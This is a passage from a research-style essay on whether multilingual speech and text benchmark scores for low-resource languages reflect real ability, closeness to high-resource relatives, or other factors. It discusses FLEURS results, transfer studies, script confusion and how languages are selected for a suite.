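People who take the score at face value can accept the objection that a model may owe its score in a low-resource language to a larger neighbouring language. An Asturian speaker who wants to search old recordings needs accurate transcripts, whether or not the model learned most of the sounds from Spanish. Keren and colleagues argue that even modest accuracy can help a community, for example by making its oral archives searchable. They report that health workers in Nigeria already use the researchers' system to transcribe Hausa in community clinics, though they do not say how accurate it is there.

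Another worry is that a model may do well only on speech that is read aloud carefully. Keren and colleagues tested this with newly collected recordings, in many of which people answered open questions in their own words. Thirteen of the languages were already in the training data from other sources. In those languages, the average character error rate was 39.5% for a model that had not trained on the new recordings and 11.5% for one that had. In languages new to the model, training on the recordings lowered the rate from 47.0% to 22.6%. So the model needed training on this kind of speech, though only a fairly small amount, even in languages it had already trained on.

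### The score mostly reflects closeness to high-resource languages

Pikuliak and Šimko (2023) argue in *Average Is Not Enough* that a multilingual average can favour a method that works only for one group of similar languages. They reanalysed results from a study of systems that find names in text in 41 languages. Method A used labelled data from several other languages, while Method B used only a small labelled set in the target language. A averaged 64.5 and B averaged 62.1, so transfer from other languages seemed to help.

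Pikuliak and Šimko then mapped languages by 289 features of grammar and sound, placing those with similar structures near each other, and marked which method had performed better in each. Method A was better only in a cluster of European languages. Method B was better in every non-European language, including Arabic, Chinese and Tamil, but A had the higher average because Germanic, Italic and Slavic languages made up 55% of the sample.

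Five European languages also did better with B: Bulgarian, Greek, Macedonian, Russian and Ukrainian. None of them uses the Latin alphabet, so Pikuliak and Šimko suspect that a shared script matters as well as shared structure. They say they chose this example because the bias was unusually clear, and they do not expect it to be this strong in most papers.

Larger suites show signs of the same problem. Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, recalculated the averages in XTREME-R so that each type of word structure counted equally, and most of the averages fell. In *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024), scores varied more among low-resource languages than among better-resourced ones, so results from a few low-resource languages are poor predictors of results for the rest. The XTREME-S composite may have the same weakness, since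 European languages account for most of its weight.

A speech recognition model can sometimes handle one language by treating it as another. Whisper does not support 19 of the 102 FLEURS languages. To get a baseline for them, *BuzzASR* set Whisper to the closest language it did support. It used Spanish for Asturian, Kazakh for Kyrgyz and Bengali for Oriya. A low error rate in Asturian would then mainly show how similar Asturian is to Spanish.

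If this view is right, however, close relatives should be the best source of transfer, and often they are not. *DonorRank* (2026) looked for each language's best "donor", the language whose data helps a recogniser most. The best donor for Malagasy, an Austronesian language, was Shona, a Bantu language with no known relation to it. The amount of data may also matter more than closeness. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which tested language models on maths problems, found that a language's resource level affected scores more than its structural distance from other languages did.

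Some of Keren and colleagues' results also look like counterexamples. The 83 languages in their Amazon group, which have no high-resource relatives, averaged a character error rate of 2.0%, compared with 9.1% for the 209 Indo-European languages. But they say that MMS-lab largely determines these group averages, so the gap may come from differences in how hard the recordings are.

Supporters of this view can reply that languages can be close without being related. Hungarian, which is not Indo-European, did better with Method A, as its neighbours did. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that the kind of similarity that matters depends on the task. Similar sentence structure best predicted transfer on grammatical tasks, and shared letter sequences best predicted it when a simple model sorted texts by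 topic. So Shona may help with Malagasy because the two sound alike in some ways, or because the recordings are similar. But this reply makes the view harder to refute, because if any similarity counts as closeness, researchers can always find one after the fact. For a fair test, they need to choose a measure of closeness before seeing the scores.

### The score measures something other than the language

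The main case for this view comes from text benchmarks. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue that popular multilingual tests measure mathematical reasoning and factual knowledge. They tested three open models, each in one version that reasons at length before answering and one that does not, on two benchmarks. MT-AIME24 is a set of competition maths problems translated from English, and INCLUDE is a set of multiple-choice questions written in each language about regional topics.

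They then compared how different tests ranked the models. MT-AIME24 ranked them almost exactly as an English maths test did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and one around 0 means that they are unrelated. With six models, 0.94 means that only two neighbours changed places. INCLUDE had a correlation of 0.83 with an English knowledge test. But neither benchmark's ranking matched user ratings on LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, where the correlations were −0.09 and −0.26. With only six models, a couple of changes in rank would shift these figures a lot. Still, the versions that reasoned at length scored far higher on both benchmarks, and users often rated them no better.

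Translated test material adds to the doubt. In the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 56% of dataset-language pairs used text translated from English, 36% used text written in the language itself, and 8% used partly adapted text. A model that memorised the English version of a test in training might do well on the translations, and searching its training data for the exact words of the translated test would not reveal this. This matters most for languages with only one test. Uppadhyay and colleagues count 48 such languages out of 219, but they also give the share as 36%, which would be about 79.

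A model can rely less on English in speech recognition, because it cannot transcribe a Wolof sentence by reasoning alone. But the case that good speech recognition scores show real ability depends on FLEURS, whose translated sentences have already appeared in training data.

One objection is that questions written in the language itself avoid the problem. Skorobogat and colleagues reply that even on INCLUDE, a model's mistakes came mostly from gaps in knowledge, which caused more than 96% of its errors in Bengali and Chinese, and not from misreading the question. Another objection is that reasoning in the test language is worth measuring. Skorobogat and colleagues found that the models nearly always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question, so a model that made a reasoning error on a Thai maths problem was usually reasoning in English.

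But these findings also suggest that the models understood the questions. If a model rarely misreads Bengali, a high score does show that it can read Bengali well enough for the test. The findings better support the claim that differences between models come from something other than how well they read the language. Reading a short question is also much easier than writing well. When Skorobogat and colleagues had models translate English passages into other languages and back, leading open models scored above 88 on a scale of translation quality for high-resource languages and below 50 for low-resource ones.

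### What each answer predicts

None of these researchers set out predictions for all four of the cases below, but their arguments imply roughly the following.

| Case | If scores show real ability | If scores mostly reflect closeness | If scores measure something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource language with a close, large relative (Galician) | High score, and a tool that speakers can use | High score, but with errors where Galician differs from Portuguese and Spanish | High score on translated text tests, with or without the relative |
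| Low-resource language without one (Georgian) | Lower score at first, and a few hours of data close most of the gap | Much lower score than Galician with the same amount of data | Text scores close to Galician's, if the model can read both |
| Spontaneous speech | More errors, but a little training on such speech removes many of them | Largest rise in errors where there is no close relative | Large rise in errors everywhere, especially for models that trained on the test sentences |
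| Tests written in the language itself | Scores similar to those on translated tests | Largest fall where there is no close relative | Large fall in most low-resource languages, including Galician |

A high score in Galician fits all three views, so it does not help us choose between them. Georgian is a better test, but only if the two languages have similar amounts of data and similar recordings. Otherwise, those differences could explain a gap between their scores.

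Spontaneous speech is expected to be harder than reading aloud, so the size of the rise in errors matters less than where it happens and how easily training reduces it. In Keren and colleagues' work, modest training cut the error rate from 39.5% to 11.5%. The ease of that improvement fits the view that scores show real ability, but the result also supports the critics, because before that training the model did badly in languages it already covered.

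Tests written in the language itself are the hardest to interpret, because the questions differ from one language to the next. *ADAGE* (2026) tests reasoning by analogy, using proverbs and other material from each culture. Accuracy was 41.3% in Amharic, 70.1% in Arabic and 93.0% in Japanese. The gap could mean that the model knows less Amharic, that it has come across fewer Amharic proverbs, or that the Amharic questions were harder. To separate these explanations, researchers would need tests with both translated and original questions of similar difficulty in each language.

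The predictions leave four points in dispute:

1. **Closeness.** Does being close to a high-resource language predict a score when the amount of data and the type of test are the same?
2. **The choice of languages.** Do benchmarks include so many similar languages that the average is higher than a speaker of an unrelated language should expect?
3. **Speech outside the test.** Do error rates on read, translated sentences carry over to conversations, phone calls and other unscripted speech?
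4. **Knowledge of the language.** Do text scores depend on what a model knows of the language, or mainly on reasoning in English, general knowledge and memorised items?

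## How far relatedness to a high-resource language predicts a score

If benchmark scores mostly reflect closeness to a high-resource language, Galician's resemblance to Portuguese and Spanish should predict a model's score in Galician. Researchers have tested this on text since 2020, in one case with 263 languages. For speech, the best evidence is a set of 2026 results for three systems on all 102 FLEURS languages. Having a high-resource relative helps, but it seems to matter less than whether the model has trained on the language itself.

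### How a relative helps

The same sentence in five languages shows what a model can transfer from a related language. The Georgian is in Latin letters here instead of the Georgian alphabet.

| Language | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English | The girl ate the bread in the kitchen |
| Galician | A nena comeu o pan na cociña |
| Portuguese | A menina comeu o pão na cozinha |
| Spanish | La niña comió el pan en la cocina |
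| Georgian | Gogom puri samzareuloshi shechama |

Four of the seven Galician words (*a*, *comeu*, *o* and *na*) are identical in Portuguese, and *pan* is identical in Spanish. Most text models cut text into frequent strings, called word pieces, and use one list of pieces for all their languages. Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, has a list of about 115,000 pieces. If *comeu* ("ate") is on such a list, the model has learned something about how it is used from many Portuguese sentences before it is given any Galician.

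Languages without high-resource relatives tend to benefit less from a shared subword vocabulary. In *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, Wu and Dredze (2020) found about half of mBERT's subwords in the Afrikaans Wikipedia but only a quarter in the Yoruba one, which is also much smaller. Shared subwords can mislead a model because the same string may mean different things in two languages (de Vries, Wieling and Nissim, 2022, *Make the Best of Cross-lingual Transfer*). For example, *polvo* means "dust" in Spanish and "octopus" in Portuguese.

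Researchers disagree about how much shared word pieces matter for transfer. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (Turc, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes one study in which languages that shared more pieces transferred better to each other, and another, using synthetic data, in which the overlap made almost no difference. Shared pieces cannot be the whole explanation, because models also transfer between languages with different scripts, which have few pieces in common.

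A model can also transfer grammar from a related language. The Galician and Portuguese sentences have the same word order, and both fuse "in" and "the" into *na*, where Spanish uses two words. A model that has learned to find the subject and object of a Portuguese sentence can do the same in Galician with almost no change. Georgian has no word for "the" and expresses "in" with the ending *-shi*. The ending *-m* on *gogom* marks the girl as the one who ate.

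For speech recognition, the model must also recognize the sounds. Galician *ñ* and Portuguese *nh* stand for the same sound. The second *c* in *cociña* is usually pronounced like the "th" in "think", as in most of Spain, rather than like the Portuguese *z*. A model trained on both Spanish and Portuguese has therefore already learned nearly all the sounds of Galician.

It still has to learn how Galician spells them. Suppose a recogniser transcribed the Galician recording as the Portuguese sentence. Three of the seven words would be wrong, for a WER of 43%. The Galician sentence has 28 characters, and correcting the transcript would take eight changes, for a CER of 29%. A Galician speaker would understand the transcript, even though it would be in Portuguese.

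### Early findings on text

In 2020, researchers mostly tested transfer in languages that either had a lot of text or were close to the language with the labelled data. *From Zero to Hero* (Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) tested distant languages and languages with little pre-training text, and found that zero-shot transfer was much weaker in both cases. Scores correlated strongly with several measures of similarity between languages, including grammar and word structure.

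Wu and Dredze fine-tuned mBERT to find names in text in 99 languages and grouped the languages by the size of their Wikipedias to see how the amount of text affected its scores. For the 30% of languages with the least text, mBERT did worse than an older system that used no pre-trained model. In the four with the smallest Wikipedias (Ido, Piedmontese, Sicilian and Yoruba), the older system averaged 93.1 and mBERT 82.2.

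Two of those four, Sicilian and Piedmontese, are close to Italian, which has one of the largest Wikipedias. They use the same alphabet as Italian and share many word pieces with it. But mBERT scored only 75.5 in Sicilian and 83.6 in Piedmontese, while the older system scored 93.2 and 98.0. So being close to Italian did not make up for the lack of text in these two languages.

To test the effect of a related language more directly, Wu and Dredze trained small BERT models from scratch, some on one language and some on two. They measured how well the models parsed sentences, that is, identified which word depends on which.

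| Language | Trained alone | With a relative | mBERT (104 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 80.1 | 81.7 (with Dutch) | 83.2 |
| Latvian | 74.2 | 74.4 (with Lithuanian) | 77.8 |

Dutch helped Afrikaans more than Lithuanian helped Latvian, possibly because the Dutch Wikipedia is more than ten times the size of the Afrikaans one, while Lithuanian and Latvian have similar amounts of text. The experiment did not pair Afrikaans with a large unrelated language, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from Dutch being related and how much came from the extra text.

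Gogoulou, Ekgren and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Monolingual Models*, found that the similarity of a model's original language to English made no difference. They took BERT models, each pre-trained on a single language, replaced their word pieces with English ones and continued pre-training on the English Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned the models on English tasks and compared them with a model pre-trained only on English.

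| Starting language | Text for the first pre-training (GB) | Average score in English |
|---|---|---|
| None (English only) | 13 | 73.0 |
| Swedish | 18 | 77.9 |
| Arabic, larger model collection | 77 | 77.0 |
| Finnish | about 48 | 76.3 |
| Dutch | 12 | 76.1 |
| Arabic, smaller model collection | 23 | 75.5 |

Dutch, one of the closest large languages to English, gave a smaller boost than the better of the two Arabic models and Finnish, which is unrelated to English. But Gogoulou and colleagues then gave every model 13 gigabytes of text in the target language, an amount no low-resource language has. Zero-shot transfer, which Lauscher and colleagues studied, depends much more on what the two languages share. The transferred models also trained for longer in total than the English-only model, which may explain part of their lead.

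Relatedness does not always predict the best source of labelled data either. Turc and colleagues fine-tuned models in one language to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them in 14 others. For Swahili, a model fine-tuned on English examples reached 94.0% of the score of a model fine-tuned on Swahili examples. A model fine-tuned on Chinese examples reached 98.8%, the best result for any language other than Swahili, though none of the 15 languages was related to Swahili. Hindi and Urdu fit the expected pattern better, despite their different scripts. In one of the two models they used, training on Hindi gave better results in Urdu than training on Urdu itself. Most of the training sets were machine-translated, so this may simply be because the Urdu set was worse.

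De Vries and colleagues separated the factors more systematically. They used part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They fine-tuned a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, separately on 65 source languages and tested each version on 105 target languages. A model averaged 94.1% in the language it was fine-tuned on and 57.4% in others. A regression then estimated how much each factor changed accuracy, with the others held constant:

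| Factor | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Target language was in pre-training | +19.2 |
| Vocabulary as different as possible, rather than as similar as possible | −12.7 |
| Source and target were both in pre-training (additional effect) | +7.4 |
| Same language family | +6.8 |
| Source language was in pre-training | +5.6 |
| Same type of writing system, such as an alphabet | +3.6 |
| Same writing system | +1.4 |
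| Same order of subject, object and verb | +1.3 |

Similar vocabulary and a shared language family both raise accuracy, but the largest factor is whether the model's earlier training included the target language. These factors explain 47% of the variation in accuracy. Another 44% comes from differences between individual languages and families that the factors do not capture, mostly on the target side. The paper prints standard errors equal to the effects for two of the factors, probably by mistake, since it reports every effect as significant.

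A model can sometimes transfer well from a language missing from its pre-training data if that data includes a very close relative. Faroese, Western Armenian and Old East Slavic were not in XLM-RoBERTa's pre-training data, but all three worked well as source languages. The data did include Icelandic, Eastern Armenian, Russian and Ukrainian. People who read Icelandic can understand written Faroese, and the same is true of Eastern Armenian for Western Armenian and of Russian or Ukrainian for Old East Slavic. The nine other source languages missing from pre-training had no such relative, and all nine transferred poorly.

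### 263 languages and nine kinds of similarity

Blaschke and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 263 languages from 33 families. They wanted to find out which kind of similarity matters for which task, because earlier studies often disagreed. All their tests were zero-shot.

For tagging and parsing, they tested models for 70 source languages on 153 target languages. These models combined representations from mBERT with others learned from the source language alone. For the remaining task, sorting sentences into seven topics, they used a simple classifier with 194 languages as both source and target. Its input was either counts of short letter sequences, the same counts after converting every script to Latin letters, or mBERT representations.

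They measured similarity between two languages in nine ways:

- two databases of grammatical features, such as word order
- sound patterns
- the set of distinct sounds each language uses
- the similarity of basic word lists
- relatedness, measured by how much of their path down the family tree two languages share
- distance on the map
- the share of characters that the training and test texts have in common
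- the share of words, word pieces or three-letter sequences that they have in common

They then calculated how well each measure predicted which source languages would work best for a given target. These are the strongest predictors:

| Task | Input | Best predictor | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | mBERT and source language | grammar (0.57) | grammar, other database (0.42) |
| Tagging | mBERT and source language | grammar (0.37) | shared words (0.33) |
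| Topics | letter sequences | shared three-letter sequences (0.65) | basic words and shared characters (0.49 each) |
| Topics | letter sequences, all in Latin script | basic words (0.61) | shared three-letter sequences and relatedness (0.55 each) |
| Topics | mBERT | shared characters (0.27) | all weaker |

Relatedness was not the best predictor for any task. It has a correlation of 0.87 with similarity in basic words, and close relatives nearly always have similar grammar. But unrelated languages can also have similar grammar, so relatedness is only a rough guide to the grammatical similarity that matters for parsing. The two measures of sound were weak predictors on all three tasks. They might matter more for speech recognition, but none of these tasks uses audio.

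The last row matters most for multilingual benchmarks, because nearly all current systems use multilingual pre-training. With mBERT representations, none of the nine measures was a strong predictor. Accuracy depended much more on whether mBERT had trained on the two languages:

| | Target language in pre-training | Target language not in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Source language in pre-training** | 68.3% | 36.1% |
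| **Source language not in pre-training** | 46.5% | 33.2% |

Adding only the source language to pre-training raised accuracy by 3 points, adding only the target raised it by 13, and adding both raised it by 35, more than double the sum of the separate gains. In the regression by de Vries and colleagues, having both languages in pre-training adds a similar 32 points for tagging.

These percentages come only from topic classification with mBERT, an old and small model, so the exact gaps would differ in other settings. They may also hide some effect of closeness. Languages in mBERT's training data are more likely to have large relatives in that data, and Blaschke and colleagues note that transfer also works well for languages closely related to a language in it. Still, both studies suggest that exposure to the target language helps more than similarity.

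Similarity is most useful for choosing training data. When Blaschke and colleagues picked the source language with the most similar grammar, parsing scores were on average 7 points below those from the best possible source, compared with 21 points below when they picked the language with the most training data. Trying the three most similar languages and keeping the best result cut the gap to 3 points.

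However, these correlations compare different source languages for the same target, so they suggest which large language would help Galician most, but not whether a model will do better in Galician than in Georgian. Blaschke and colleagues avoided comparing scores across target languages because the test texts differ in difficulty. FLEURS makes that comparison easier because it uses the same sentences in every language.

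### Three systems on FLEURS in 2026

The August 2026 report on *FireRedAudio*, a speech model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, gives error rates for all 102 languages. The developers also tested two rivals, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus from Alibaba and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. The table shows 12 of the languages that they scored by word error rate, in percent. The fourth column gives the size of each language's Wikipedia file in megabytes, from Wu and Dredze (2020), as a rough guide to how much text exists in that language.

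| Language | Group | Closest large relative | Wikipedia | FireRedAudio | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galician | Romance | Portuguese | 177–354 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Asturian | Romance | Spanish | 177–354 | 12.4 | 17.5 | 32.4 |
| Occitan | Romance | Catalan, French | 44–88 | 16.9 | 55.7 | 38.0 |
| Kabuverdianu | Portuguese-based creole | Portuguese | not listed | 13.8 | 56.1 | 45.7 |
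| Luxembourgish | Germanic | German | 22–44 | 26.9 | 36.6 | 31.2 |
| Afrikaans | Germanic | Dutch | 44–88 | 15.7 | 12.2 | 15.2 |
| Icelandic | Germanic | Norwegian | 22–44 | 21.8 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Bosnian | Slavic | Croatian | 88–177 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Serbian | Slavic | Croatian | 354–707 | 17.3 | 29.2 | 15.5 |
| Hungarian | Uralic | none close | 707–1,414 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Georgian | Kartvelian | none | 88–177 | 15.3 | 25.3 | 7.3 |
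| Oromo | Cushitic | none | not listed | 67.3 | 69.4 | 67.8 |

Knowing that a language is Romance does little to predict its score. On Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, error rates within the group run from 1.1% in Italian to 56.1% in Kabuverdianu, the creole of Cape Verde. Galician does score close to Portuguese, as their relatedness would suggest, with error rates near 5% on all three systems compared with 2% to 3% for Portuguese. But Asturian, Occitan and Kabuverdianu are also close to large Romance languages, and their error rates are much higher.

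Languages with no high-resource relative can also score well. Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish have plenty of data of their own, and their average word error rate (WER) is 8.8% on FireRedAudio, 3.8% on Qwen and 4.9% on Gemini. Asturian, Occitan, Kabuverdianu and Luxembourgish all have a high-resource relative, but their averages on the same systems are 17.5%, 41.5% and 36.8%. The long words in Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish should make a low WER harder to reach, so the true gap may be wider.

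A fairer test of relatedness would compare languages that all have little data. Twenty-five FLEURS languages scored by WER are missing from Wu and Dredze's list, which covers most of the hundred or so largest Wikipedias. One of them, Kabuverdianu, gets most of its vocabulary from Portuguese, and few of the others have a high-resource relative that close.

| System | Kabuverdianu | Median of the other 24 languages |
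|---|---|---|
| FireRedAudio | 13.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 56.1 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.7 | 36.8 |

Kabuverdianu does much better than the typical language in this group on FireRedAudio, but worse on the other two systems. This is only one language, and the 24 may have more speech data, but it shows that being related to a large language does not guarantee a better score.

Differences between systems suggest that training data affects scores. All three systems transcribed the same recordings in each language, but their error rates ranged from 4.5% to 21.8% in Icelandic, 7.3% to 25.3% in Georgian, and 17.5% to 93.8% in Amharic. Relatedness and recording quality can't explain these gaps because they were the same for every system, so the systems must have differed in their data or training methods. The results don't include hours of training speech per language, so it is impossible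 to say how much each factor contributed. The FireRed team's prompts may also have affected the rivals' scores.

The amount of text online is a poor proxy for hours of transcribed speech. Asturian and Galician have Wikipedias in the same size band, but the error rate for Asturian is about three to seven times as high. Icelandic and Luxembourgish both have small Wikipedias, but Qwen's error rate is 4.5% in Icelandic and 36.6% in Luxembourgish. Galician and Icelandic probably have far more transcribed speech than Asturian and Luxembourgish. Galician has its own public television and official status in its region, and Icelandic is the main language of a state, whereas Asturian has no official status. That would fit Occhini and colleagues' finding that languages with official status have more models.

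### Script: Serbian and Bosnian

Bosnian and Serbian are so similar that many linguists treat them as varieties of one language. De Vries and colleagues describe Croatian, another of these varieties, as effectively the same language as Serbian in structure and written form. Yet Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus has an error rate of 5.4% in Bosnian and 29.2% in Serbian. The gap is smaller for FireRedAudio and Gemini, but both have about twice the error rate in Serbian as in Bosnian.

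The most likely reason is the alphabet. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, but FLEURS transcribes Serbian in Cyrillic and Bosnian in Latin. If a system transcribes a Serbian recording in Latin letters, nearly every word counts as wrong, even though a Serbian reader could easily read it.

Other Serbian results support this. ElevenLabs' product page *Free Serbian Speech to Text Transcription* reports a WER on FLEURS of 4.4% for the company's own system and between 92.2% and 100% for three rivals. Systems that can transcribe other Slavic languages are unlikely to get almost every Serbian word wrong unless their output is in the other alphabet. The recordings are not hard to transcribe, since *Whisper Medium Sr Fleurs*, a version of Whisper that a developer fine-tuned on Serbian, has a WER of 7.9% according to its model card.

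As a rough calculation, suppose that Qwen's error rate is 100% on Serbian sentences it writes in Latin letters and 5.4%, as in Bosnian, on the rest. Its overall Serbian error rate would reach 29.2% if it wrote about a quarter of the sentences in Latin letters. For FireRedAudio and Gemini, the same calculation gives about a tenth. This explanation remains an inference because the FireRedAudio report gives only error rates, without the transcripts. Converting every transcript to one alphabet before scoring would be an easy way to check it, since each Serbian Cyrillic letter has a fixed Latin equivalent.

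Speech recognition models often write in the wrong script. Rahman (2026), in *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, tested ten models on ten FLEURS languages and measured the share of characters in the expected script, which requires no correct transcript for comparison. In 21 of the 100 model-language combinations, fewer than 10% of the characters were in the expected script, and 20 of those 21 involved Whisper. An ordinary error rate does not distinguish these transcripts from nonsense.

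A related language can lower a score if a model confuses the two scripts, as Hindi did for Urdu in the 2022 baseline for XTREME-S. The three 2026 systems have word error rates of 9.1%, 15.3% and 17.6% in Urdu, so they must now mostly use the right script. Script confusion may still affect Tajik, a variety of Persian written in Cyrillic. Gemini's error rate is 41.3% in Tajik and 12.2% in Persian, while Qwen's rates are 10.3% and 8.6%.

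Script also affects how much a model can use what it learned in pre-training. XLM-RoBERTa was pre-trained on Serbian only in Cyrillic, but the tagging data that de Vries and colleagues used was in Latin letters. Serbian still worked well as a source language because the pre-training data included Croatian in Latin letters. Sanskrit's pre-training text was in Devanagari and its tagging data was mainly in Latin letters. It had no substitute comparable to Croatian, and it transferred poorly.

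### Spelling, and why reading is easier than writing

A model can learn the sounds and most of the words of a language from a related language, but not its spelling. "Girl", "bread" and "kitchen" are *Mädchen*, *Brot* and *Küche* in German and *Meedchen*, *Brout* and *Kichen* in Luxembourgish. A recogniser that wrote the German forms would get no credit, even though it had identified all three words correctly. Kabuverdianu often spells words of Portuguese origin by sound, including its own name, which is *cabo-verdiano* in Portuguese. A model that relies on Portuguese spelling would have a high error rate in Kabuverdianu, even if it identified most of the words.

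Some languages also have more than one accepted spelling. Occitan has two main spelling systems and several dialects, so a good Occitan transcript can differ from the FLEURS reference. The word for "milk" is *mlijeko* in Bosnian but *mleko* in Serbian as spoken in Serbia. Standard scoring counts any difference from a single reference transcript as a mistake (Samardzic et al., 2024, *Mak na konac*). Samardzic et al.'s benchmark for Croatian and Serbian uses several reference transcripts instead.

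Spelling matters much less when a model only has to understand a text. Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, had three language models translate 997 sentences into English from several languages. Three were low-resource: Aranese, a variety of Occitan from the Spanish Pyrenees; Guarani, an Indigenous language spoken mainly in Paraguay; and Jinghpaw, a Sino-Tibetan language spoken mainly in northern Myanmar. All three use the Latin alphabet, so script cannot explain the differences between them. These are the BLEU scores, with German for comparison:

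| Model | German | Aranese | Guarani | Jinghpaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 35.4 | 16.4 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 36.9 | 19.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Olmo 3 (7 billion) | 35.4 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Aranese scored about half as high as German and several times as high as Jinghpaw and Guarani, but the models were not clearly better at predicting Aranese text than text in those two languages. Sakajo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Qwen3's average was 290 in Aranese, 297 in Jinghpaw and 434 in Guarani, against 13 in German. Gemma 3's average was higher in Aranese than in Guarani. These averages are unstable because a few sentences had extremely high values. Still, they suggest that a model can translate Aranese moderately well without being able to predict it well, much as someone who knows Spanish and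 French can follow an Aranese text but not write one.

Sakajo and colleagues attribute Aranese's lead to its similarity to English. They also compared how each model organises a sentence internally. At every layer, they linked the word pieces with the most similar representations into a tree, then counted the changes needed to turn a sentence's tree into the tree for its English version. In the two multilingual models, the trees for German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian were about equally close to the English ones, despite the languages' very different grammar. The trees for the three low-resource languages were further away, with Aranese the closest and Jinghpaw the furthest. So similarity to English mattered only among the low-resource languages.

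The study cannot show whether English is the relative that helped, because Aranese was the only Romance language it included. Aranese shares far more words with Catalan, Spanish and French, and the models were probably trained on a great deal of text in all three. The test would be more informative if it added a second Romance language with little text and a high-resource language as unlike English as Jinghpaw is.

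The contrast between reading and writing may help explain the FLEURS results. WERs for Occitan speech recognition range from 16.9% to 55.7%, while much smaller models can translate its Aranese variety into rough English. The systems and tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a transcript has to be in Occitan and match the reference spelling, whereas a translation only requires the model to recognise enough words. A high-resource relative should therefore help more on benchmarks that test understanding than on those that test transcription.

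### Recording quality

Each language in FLEURS has its own readers, rooms and microphones. As in Meta's results, clear recordings can make a language look easy, and a model can score below its real ability when the recordings are noisy.

Comparing systems on one language removes this problem, since they all transcribe the same recordings. It can also hint at where the recordings or transcripts may be at fault. For most low-resource languages, the three systems' error rates differ widely. In Somali, they range from 42.4% to 60.7%. In Oromo, a related language with tens of millions of speakers, they are 67.3%, 69.4% and 67.8%. Neither language has a high-resource relative. Three companies with different training data would be unlikely to have such similar error rates in Oromo if the result depended mainly on how much Oromo each had collected.

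One possible cause is spelling. Oromo doubles letters to mark long vowels and consonants, so a recogniser that misjudges the length of one sound gets the whole word wrong. Character error rates would show whether this happened, but the report gives only WER for Oromo. Poor recordings, or transcripts that do not match what the readers said, could have the same effect. Researchers could check this by asking Oromo speakers to transcribe a sample of the recordings. If the speakers also disagreed with the reference transcripts on many words, the score would mainly reflect the test set, and Oromo's lack of a large relative would explain little of it.

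## Whether the choice of languages raises the average

People often use a suite's average to judge how well models handle languages outside it, which is reasonable only if those languages resemble the ones in the suite. Most suites favour languages with plenty of data, which models handle best, so their averages are higher than a speaker of a typical low-resource language should expect.

### How languages get into a suite

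Hu and colleagues started with the languages of the 100 largest Wikipedias and kept every one that appeared in at least three of the datasets they planned to use for XTREME. This gave them 19 languages, mostly Indo-European or major world languages. They then added 21 languages, each from a less represented family and found in at least one of the datasets. All 40 languages therefore already had at least one test.

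Existing data also determined which languages XTREME-S covers. FLEURS covers languages that already had translations of the FLoRes sentences. Conneau and colleagues took the 14 VoxPopuli languages with more than ten hours of transcribed speech.

A suite can also cover many more languages than its typical task does. XTREME-R has 50 languages, but according to *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, only three of its tasks cover more than 15. One of its question-answering tasks covers seven.

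Linguists call this convenience sampling, and they try to avoid it when they make claims about language in general. Languages that put the verb before its object, for example, tend to put words like "in" before the noun. Anyone who tested that claim on Galician, Portuguese and Spanish would be counting one pattern inherited from Latin three times. Linguists have two main ways around the problem:

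- A **probability sample** contains languages that are as independent of each other as possible, for instance by avoiding several from the same family. It suits questions about what is typical. The larger the sample, the harder it is to keep relatives out.
- A **variety sample** contains as many different kinds of language as possible, including rare ones. It suits questions about whether a claim survives the extremes.

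A benchmark designer can choose languages to measure how a model does in a typical language or to find out how badly it can fail. Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues (2020) took the second approach in *XCOPA*, which tests reasoning about cause and effect in 11 languages, including Haitian Creole and a variety of Quechua. They argue that languages with plenty of data tend to come from the same families and regions. That makes transfer between them easier, so a test that uses only such languages overestimates how well a model will do elsewhere.

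### Measuring how diverse a set of languages is

To compare XCOPA with other tests, Ponti and colleagues defined three indices:

- The **family index** is the number of language families divided by the number of languages.
- The **geography index** measures how evenly the languages are spread over six large regions of the world. It is an entropy, which is 0 if all the languages are in one region and highest if every region has the same number.
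- The **typology index** does the same for the structure of the languages. For each of 103 yes-or-no features, it takes the entropy of the answers across the languages, then averages the 103 results. A feature that half the languages have contributes 1, and one that a tenth of them have contributes 0.47.

| Test | What it tests | Family | Geography | Typology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | cause and effect | 1 | 1.67 | 0.41 |
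| TyDiQA | question answering | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| XNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| XQuAD | question answering | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| MLQA | question answering | 0.66 | 0 | 0.32 |
| PAWS-X | recognising paraphrases | 0.66 | 0 | 0.31 |

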